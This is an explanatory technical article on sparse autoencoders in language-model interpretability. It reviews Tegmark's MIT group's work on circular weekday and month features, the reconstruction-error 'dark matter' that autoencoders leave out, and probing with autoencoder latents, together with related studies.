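# Sparse autoencoders under test: the work of Max Tegmark's MIT group on multi-dimensional features, reconstruction error and probing

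## What sparse autoencoders assume, and what the MIT group set out to test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or a mention of a dog. From late 2023, SAEs became one of the most popular tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Between May 2024 and February 2025, Joshua Engels, Subhash Kantamneni, Max Tegmark and several co-authors released three papers that test how far SAEs fulfil that hope. Tegmark leads a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Engels and Kantamneni worked.

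### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers.

Reading those numbers one at a time mostly fails because a single neuron in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that superposition causes this, meaning that a model stores more features (properties of the input that it represents in its activations) than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows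 exponentially with *d*. A model can therefore give each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference between features.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent nine times out of ten, it represented all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

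The arithmetic of the pentagon shows why this works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of the angle); all other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and a cut-off a little above 0.31 removes every false reading. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same activation, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the vector. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once.

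Crosstalk is much milder in more dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations, packed 16,384 feature directions into 768 dimensions, and each direction's largest overlap with any other averaged only about 0.15. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, and a dot product has to recover each of them, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as *k*² log *m*. Half of the proof uses the fact that if every overlap is below ε/*k*, then *k* active features can together disturb a reading by no more than ε. Because the growth is logarithmic in *m*, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but twice as many simultaneous features need about four times as many dimensions.

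### The linear representation hypothesis

All this takes for granted that a feature is a direction. The usual name for that assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, and it bundles two claims that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, pulled apart. One is that every feature is one-dimensional: it lies along a single line, and only its strength varies. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of features. Written out for an input text $t$, the two together give

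$$x(t) = \sum_i f_i(t)\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(t)$ is a single number, zero for most features on any given text.

An activation can be a sparse sum of features even if some features are not one-dimensional. If $f_i(t)$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and $v_i$ is a matrix with one column for each number in the list, the sum is still sparse, but each feature occupies a plane or another small subspace. Engels and colleagues questioned only one-dimensionality and kept the sparse sum. Their preprint was originally titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which set off a debate about what "linear" ought to mean. A feature that fills a plane is still linear in the sense that it stays within a linear subspace, and the revised title, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allows for that sense.

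### How a sparse autoencoder works

The training procedure for an SAE is based on the hypothesis. Each entry in the SAE's dictionary, called a latent, has a fixed direction and an activation strength that varies by token. The SAE processes an activation $x$ in three steps.

1. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds an offset, which yields one score per latent.
2. An activation function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The scores that survive are the strengths $z$.
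3. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly shortened:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so as to minimise the loss

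$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The term $S(z)$ penalises activity among the latents, and designs differ mainly in how they enforce this sparsity. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, and a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. That penalty also shrinks strengths that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage at OpenAI with TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* highest scores, set the rest to zero and need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and use a penalty based on the number of active latents, whatever their strength.

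An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary. The SAEs in the MIT papers on Gemma models range from about 16,000 latents to a million, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, often between 50 and a few hundred.

A third number describes how well the SAE rebuilds its input. R², or explained variance, compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the squared error of a trivial rival that always guesses the average activation:

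$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always guesses the mean activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1 − R², so an SAE with an R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

The encoder adds a further requirement to the two claims of the hypothesis. It is one linear map and a cut-off, so it can find a feature only if something close to a dot product can recover that feature from the activation. Garg and colleagues call this linear accessibility, and they showed that it is a stronger requirement than the sparse sum. A decoding method that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation needs a number of dimensions that grows only in proportion to *k*, up to a logarithmic factor. A model could therefore represent features as a sparse sum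 but pack them too tightly for an SAE's encoder to separate.

Someone who already knows which property to look for can use a probe instead of a dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a given property, using examples that people have labelled. The most common kind, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ of the entries of the activation, and logistic regression turns that sum into a probability. If the target is a quantity rather than a yes or no, the same weighted sum is an ordinary linear regression, and R² measures how well it fits. An SAE, by contrast, is trained without labels, so people have to work out afterwards what its latents mean.

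### Why good reconstruction does not prove discovery

The loss does not refer to the variables the model computes with. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovering a model's true structure as a separate outcome from reconstruction and sparsity. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could devote one latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with the lowest possible L0, but reveal no structure.

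A finite SAE can also merge separate features that often occur together. Suppose that a model has separate features for "tree" and "sidewalk", and that the two nearly always occur together in the training text. A single latent pointing along the sum of their directions reconstructs most of these activations, and the loss is lower than with two separate latents because fewer latents are active.

Researchers can measure how often this happens only on artificial data, where they know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly the right width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reached an R² of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of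 the true directions, but the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9%, almost all from among the most frequent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK, a variant that distributes its active latents over a whole batch of inputs, recovered three of the 3,200 at an R² of 0.67.

The mismatch between reconstruction and feature recovery also appears in less crowded spaces. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions is far more crowded than anyone supposes a language model to be, but the artificial activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have 34 active features in 768 dimensions. There, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best but reconstructed poorly. Another design, which picks its latents one at a time, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the crosstalk between directions and did not learn the features.

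Researchers have no list of a real language model's true features to check an SAE against. Benchmarks are hard to check for the same reason. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that researchers can check whether a benchmark score tracks SAE quality only on synthetic models.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more hopeful view. They proved that if the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, and the data contain a wide enough variety of feature combinations, then the true dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least twice as many latents on some input. They also proved that wider SAEs, at a suitable L0, should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. Much of what a small SAE learns should therefore reappear in every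 larger one, which can be tested without a list of the true features. On two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with some 4,000 latents had counterparts in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

That is evidence that SAEs find something stable. It is weaker evidence that the model uses it, because the theorem assumes that each feature is a single number, which is one of the points in dispute.

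### Three questions and who asked them

Engels later combined the three studies in an MIT thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, May 2025), with Tegmark as adviser. One study examines the shape of a feature, another the part of an activation that the dictionary leaves out, and the third the use of the latents for a practical task.

Tegmark's group asked whether some features need more than one dimension. An SAE assigns each latent a single direction, so it would scatter such a feature over many latents. Engels, Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao, Wes Gurnee and Tegmark, all at MIT, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use that circle to calculate with dates. Their paper first appeared in May 2024 and was published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

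Researchers began studying the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct after Gao and colleagues noticed that reconstruction error does not seem to approach zero as SAEs grow. Their curves fit much better with a constant error floor added. Engels, Tegmark and Logan Smith, an independent researcher, called the unreconstructed part "dark matter" and asked what it consists of. Their paper came out in October 2024 and was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. They found that a linear map of the activation predicts about half of the reconstruction error, which they called the linear error, and that the nonlinear remainder behaves differently.

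The probing study most directly addresses the lack of a list of true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if latents match the concepts a model uses, they should help with a task that has a measurable outcome. They chose to detect known concepts under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels, and compared probes trained on a few selected latents with simpler baseline methods. The SAE probes gave no consistent advantage. In the thesis, Engels presents this as a test of whether SAEs find the "true" atomic features of a model. The paper's interpretation is more cautious and includes the possibility that even a dictionary of true features might help a probe only mildly.

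The MIT group wrote this last paper with outside researchers. Kantamneni and Engels led it jointly in the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's stream of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs junior researchers with mentors. According to the statement of contributions, Nanda was the primary senior author and provided "leadership, direction, and advice throughout", while Tegmark and Senthooran Rajamanoharan advised and edited. The paper first appeared in February 2025, then at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July.

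## Features that need more than one dimension: the circle of weekdays

To claim that language models have multi-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues first needed a definition that excludes two one-dimensional features merely grouped together. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

### Two tests for irreducibility

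In their definition, a *d*-dimensional feature assigns a list of *d* numbers to every input on which it is active. Over a large body of text, these lists form a cloud of points in *d* dimensions. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the cloud, followed by a split of its coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, makes the cloud either separable or a mixture.

A cloud is separable if *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of a place as an example. Both are active whenever a text mentions a place, but as long as they vary independently, they are two separate features that occur together.

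A cloud is a mixture if it consists of parts that do not overlap and *b* is constant in one of them. Dog breeds are an example, if the model gives each breed its own axis. A text about a poodle leaves the beagle axis at zero, so the breeds are separate features that never occur together.

Real activations are too noisy to meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no conditions with two scores, the separability index $S$ and the ε-mixture index $M_\epsilon$:

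$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; \mathbb{P}\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that *a* reveals about *b*, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A low $S$ means the feature nearly splits into independent parts. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of the points that fits into one thin flat band. The parameter $v$ sets the band's orientation, $c$ sets its position, and $\epsilon$ (0.1 in the experiments) sets its thickness relative to the spread of the points. A high $M_\epsilon$ suggests a mixture. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

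For example, suppose that seven breeds of dog are equally common and that each is a point at distance 1 along its own axis. Six of the seven points are at exactly zero along the first axis, so $M_\epsilon$ is 6/7, or 0.86. Suppose instead that the seven weekdays are the corners of a regular heptagon. No straight line passes through more than two corners, and the band is too narrow to include a third, so $M_\epsilon$ is 2/7, or 0.29. The heptagon is not separable either. Even in the most favourable rotation, one coordinate narrows the day down to one or two candidates, which amounts to 1.95 bits of mutual information between the coordinates, compared with zero if they were independent.

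Multi-dimensional features take up more room than single directions. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the activation, but the minimum they guarantee shrinks quickly as the features gain dimensions. The exponent for planes is a quarter of the exponent for lines. If that minimum is close to the true number, training should strongly favor using as few dimensions per feature as possible.

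### Finding the circles

The search exploited a side effect of the SAE's sparsity penalty. Two latents are enough to span a plane, but both would then have to be active at almost every point of a circle. An SAE pays less if it places many latents around the circle and activates only those near the current point. Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial circles. An SAE with two latents used both on every input and, because strengths cannot be negative, also had to move the centre of the circle with its decoder offset. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active at a time. Neighbouring latents then point in similar directions, which gives a way to find them:

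1. Group the latents of an SAE by the cosine similarity of their directions.
2. Run activations through the SAE with every latent outside one group switched off, and keep the tokens on which at least one latent in the group is active.
3. Plot these partial reconstructions along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and look for shapes or compute the two indices.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the method sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century were each arranged in order around a circle. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component reflected intensity, and the circle's radius varied with it, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. The days and months appeared again in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, with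 "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

Engels and colleagues found these clusters by eye and scored them afterwards. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by $S$ times $1 - M_\epsilon$, the day, month and year clusters came 9th, 28th and 15th. These ranks are good support for the indices, but they depend somewhat on the formula. Under another way of combining the two scores, the month cluster fell to 105th.

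Few other clusters had a recognisable structure. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, suspected a streetlight effect, since earlier work on small networks that do modular arithmetic had primed researchers to notice circles. In a comment under that essay, one of the paper's authors reported looking at 500 plots for GPT-2 and about 2,000 for Mistral, where only the days and months seemed clearly interesting. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, were missed by the clustering, or appeared in a form they did not recognise.

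### Testing whether the model uses the circle

A shape in the activations may be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts that call for arithmetic on a cycle, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Seven start days and seven durations give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve start months and twelve durations give 144 month prompts.

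| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing among the valid answers would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 cannot do the task even though it has the circles. The causal experiments therefore used the other two models.

The first step was to locate the circle in the activation at the start-day token. The researchers reduced each activation $x$ to its five main principal components with a matrix $W$, and fitted a linear map $P$, the circular probe, that sends start day α as nearly as possible to its place on a circle:

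$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \big[\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big]$$

They then overwrote the activation so that the probe would read a different day, α′. With the projection of the average written out, the formula is

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^T P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - P W \bar{x}\big)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts and $P^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $P$, turns a point on the circle back into principal components. The new activation holds the position of day α′ on the circle and is average in every other respect. Nothing else about the original day survives at that token in that layer, so if the model now answers as though the prompt had named day α′, two numbers were enough to tell it the start day.

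In the early layers, this worked almost as well as transplanting the whole layer's activation from a prompt with the other day. It usually worked better than transplanting all five principal components. That comparison is uneven, because the five-component version left the rest of the original activation in place, which could still encode the old day. When the researchers tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the model's answer depended on the angle. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the start day to the last token of the prompt.

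A circular probe might find a circle simply because it was fitted to one, so the researchers repeated the experiment in the plane that SAE clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral without using labels for the days. They measured the score (logit) of the original answer minus that of the new answer, so lower is better. At layer 8, a circle fitted in the SAE's plane scored −2.01, worse than the ordinary circular probe's −2.58. When moved unchanged to layer 6, the ordinary probe failed, scoring 0.029, while the SAE's plane still gave −2.32. This is some of the paper's best evidence that the SAE had found a feature of the model, and not just a pattern specific to one set of prompts at one layer.

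### How the model does the addition

These experiments show where the model reads the start day, but not how it gets from Monday and two days to Wednesday. Engels and colleagues traced the calculation to the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) at the last token. In layer 25 of Mistral, they found a circle for the answer after subtracting everything that the start day and the duration could explain separately.

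In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a mechanism for ordinary addition. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that all three represent a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. A model can add on a circle by adding angles, as on a clock face. On the circle of period 10, for example, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees. This is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

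In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. Patching in the fitted helix for one of the numbers raised the logit of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for the same number of principal components. The helix did worse than the principal components on multiplication by 1.5, so it is probably only part of how a model represents numbers.

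In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds in ordinary base 10 instead of using the same method on the weekday circle, with a full turn every seven days. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. They located the addition in layer 18, at the last token. The circle of months is present at the start-month token throughout, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the sum.

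The causal evidence is strong. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the activation from a month prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, the model produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never produced a month. On some month prompts that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it still represented the correct sum of 30 internally. Switching off 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are a subset of these 28.

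Llama 3.1 8B takes the start month from the month circle and does the addition with number circles that have periods such as 5 and 10. Engels and colleagues therefore went too far, at least for this model, in calling the weekday and month circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. The number circles also need two dimensions, so the case for multi-dimensional features still holds, but the shape of an input is a poor guide to the algorithm. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps, and Mistral may work differently.

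### The dispute over the word "linear"

The weekday circle lies in a plane, and the feature's vector in that plane adds to the rest of the activation just as a one-dimensional feature's would. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, responded to the first version of the paper by distinguishing linearity from one-dimensionality, which the earlier work had conflated. He proposed to call a representation linear if features combine by addition and a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction. He considered the number of dimensions less important, because most interpretability methods could adapt to planes but would be undermined if addition or scaling failed.

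The weekday feature is linear by this standard. Olah's requirements imply that a multi-dimensional feature consists of rays from a common origin, with different angles representing different meanings. The cone in GPT-2 fits this description, as does the way Mistral's answers change with the angle. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction and changed their paper's title to match.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation that does break the rule. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks stored tokens from every position along the same set of directions and used a different scale of vector length for each position. Shortening a token's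 vector therefore changes its position in the sequence rather than its strength. The researchers called these onion representations because one has to peel off the larger layers to get at the smaller ones.

In networks with a state of 64 numbers, swapping a token by its size worked 87% of the time, while looking for a separate linear subspace for each position never worked. In networks with 1,024 numbers, the linear method succeeded every time. Networks therefore seem to learn onions only when they are short of space, and nobody in this exchange showed one in a large language model. Onions are still a much cleaner counterexample than the circle to the claim that neural networks *only* learn linear representations.

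Olah also pointed out that any circle can be described as a family of one-dimensional features, one for each point, and that a heptagon with nothing between its corners looks much like seven separate features. Olah suggested that continuity would favour the multi-dimensional reading, for example if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tested this on Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day shifted towards the day before and the late version towards the day after. However, they took these activations from layer 30 of 32, well after the model has copied the start day elsewhere, and did not check whether the in-between positions affect its answers.

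Their statistical definition of irreducibility cannot settle this either, because it depends only on which inputs occur together, not on what the model does with them. They considered an alternative definition based on whether a subspace can be split without changing the model's output, but it requires a fixed set of prompts, so it cannot be used to search for unknown features.

### Where the circles come from

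Superposition alone does not explain why the days lie in order, since, as Mendel pointed out, any arrangement of nearly perpendicular directions would satisfy it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the order from how often words occur near each other in text. For two months, this frequency depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February occur together about as often as November and December. In a table of these frequencies, each row repeats the pattern of the row above, shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. Word embeddings, simple models that assign each word one vector, learn the strongest of these eigenvectors. The strongest pair is the sine and cosine that complete one cycle per year. Plotting one against the other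 puts the months on a circle in calendar order, to which the faster, weaker waves add ripples.

Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embeddings and found that the predicted shapes match those in large language models. The circle of months survived even when they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season.

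Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the proof to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, two chords occur together roughly as often as the pair produced by transposing or inverting both. Given this symmetry, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The chords' actual embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98.

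This work makes the circles less surprising and less informative. They appear in GPT-2 and in a word embedding that does no arithmetic, so finding a circle is not evidence that a model calculates with it. The work also suggests that such shapes should be common, yet the clustering found only a handful.

### How sparse autoencoders spread a shape over many latents

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape such as a circle, and they found several in Llama 3.1 8B, including shapes for temperature, age and colour. An SAE could "capture" such a shape, their term for representing it with a small, fixed group of latents that spans its subspace and is active at every point. Alternatively, it could tile the shape, with each latent covering one region. They call tiling "shattering"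 if the regions hardly overlap, and "dilution" if many redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

On artificial shapes with known structure, SAEs came closest to capture when the number of active latents was about right, and moved into dilution when it was too high. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama and counted how many latents it took to rebuild each shape. The reconstructions kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which is a sign of dilution. In the shape for calendar years, many latents fired only for years with a particular final digit and others indicated the decade, so someone inspecting one of these latents would see little sign of a timeline.

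This matches what Engels and colleagues expected SAEs to do with a circle, but it casts doubt on their method for finding which latents belong together, because two latents that cover different parts of a shape need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and compared five measures of similarity. Cosine similarity failed to recover the three groups. The two best measures were the probability that one latent is active given that another is, and an estimate from the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, of how strongly each pair tends to be active together or separately after accounting for their overall frequencies and the other latents.

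The paper's co-author who commented on Mendel's essay had reported the opposite for GPT-2 and Mistral: grouping latents by cosine similarity gave interesting clusters, but grouping them by how often they fire together did not. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. A simple count of joint firings gives a low score to latents for Monday and Friday, which rarely fire together, whereas the Ising model treats a strong tendency not to fire together as a link. The question remains open because a measure of joint firing also did well in the newer test, though that test covered only nine latents, chosen in advance with labelled data.

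Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain scientific measurements are. The 2024 search therefore probably missed at least some cases because its clustering could not find them. Bhalla and colleagues still regard regrouping as a workaround, because latents that contribute to several shapes blur the statistics it relies on.

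## Dark matter: the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder misses

Regrouping latents can only recover structure that an SAE has rebuilt in the first place. Part of every activation is missing from the reconstruction, and widening the dictionary recovers less and less of it. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 SAEs with a formula in the number of latents, $n$, and the number active at once, $k$:

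$$L(n,k) = A\,k^{\beta_k}\,n^{\beta_n + \gamma \log k} + B\,k^{\eta}$$

Here $A$, $B$ and the Greek letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second does not depend on $n$, so it is a floor that extra width cannot lower. Doubling the number of active latents, $k$, lowers the floor by only about 6%, given the fitted η of −0.085.

Gao and colleagues suspected that activations contain a component without sparse structure, such as random noise, and trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise for comparison. According to a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the error fell roughly as width to the power −0.04 on noise and −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the width therefore removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on the activations. Noise within activations could produce a near-floor in the error, but this comparison does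 not show that it does.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the FVU with the curve $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. On this curve, going from 16,000 latents to a million cuts the unexplained variance from 31% to 22%, and at least 18.6% would remain at any width. The 18.6% floor is an extrapolation for one kind of SAE, and nobody has proved that other methods can't go lower.

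### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of this missing part, their "dark matter", a linear map could predict from the activation. They defined the SAE error as the activation minus its reconstruction, and looked for the matrix $b^*$ that predicts it best:

$$\mathrm{SaeError}(x) = x - \hat{x}, \qquad b^* = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b\,x - \mathrm{SaeError}(x) \rVert^2$$

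The prediction is the linear error, and whatever it misses is the nonlinear error:

$$\mathrm{LinearError}(x) = b^* x, \qquad \mathrm{NonlinearError}(x) = \mathrm{SaeError}(x) - b^* x$$

(The regressions also include an offset, which the formulas leave out.) The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained when the linear prediction is added to the reconstruction:

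$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + b^* x\big)$$

In an invented example, an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and adding the linear prediction lowers that to 18%. The linear error then accounts for 12% of the variance and the nonlinear error for 18%.

A linear map can predict the error well if the SAE has not learned some features. Suppose a model has three perpendicular features and the SAE has latents for two of them. The error is then the activation's component along the third direction, which is a linear function of the activation. If the SAE instead activates the wrong latents, or gives the right ones the wrong strengths, the error depends on which scores pass the cut-off, and a linear map cannot fully reproduce that.

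Shrinkage can also make an SAE's error linearly predictable, but it does not fully explain the results for Gemma. An SAE that returned exactly 90% of every activation would have an error of 0.1 times the activation, which a linear map could predict perfectly. The SAEs for Gemma return vectors about 10% too short. If this were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

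### How predictable the error is

They tested 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and left out the first 200 positions of each, where activations are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This gave about 247,000 activations. They fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000.

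The size of the error was the easiest thing to predict. A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted the squared length of the error vector with an R² between 70% and 95%. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the identity of the token, did much worse, except that token identity was the best predictor in the first few layers.

R² for the error vector itself ranged from 15% to 72%, and it fell as SAEs became wider or had more active latents. The paper's abstract summarizes the results as "over 90%" for the size and "about half" for the vector, which hides how much they vary. The vector score is an average over the activation's coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this average need not equal the share of the error's total variance explained, because some coordinates vary more than others.

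Large SAEs also failed on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. Researchers can therefore try a new design at small scale and forecast where a large version will do badly.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0, so all the improvement from extra width came from lower linear error. In the other four layers where the group could vary the width, the nonlinear error fell somewhat, although few SAEs were available there. The constant nonlinear error was thus found only in two middle layers, and extending it to SAEs of any size, as the paper's main figure does, is a guess.

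### Three possible sources

To explain these patterns, Engels and colleagues assumed that only part of an activation is a sparse sum of features and added a dense remainder:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

Here $n$ counts the model's features, $y_i$ is the direction of a feature and $w_i$ its strength. The dense part could be noise, onion-like representations or anything else that does not fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace. If an SAE learns approximate versions $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ of the $m$ most common features, its error has three parts:

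$$\mathrm{SaeError}(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} + \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}}$$

(The paper's appendix prints the last sum with the opposite sign, which does not fit its own definition of the error.)

Only the unlearned features should become fewer as the SAE grows. In the middle layers, only the linear error shrinks with width, so Engels and colleagues concluded that it contains most of the unlearned features. They assigned most of the dense part to the linear error too, because the fitted floor for the total error is higher than the flat line for the nonlinear error. By elimination, the nonlinear error consists mainly of mistakes that the SAE introduces.

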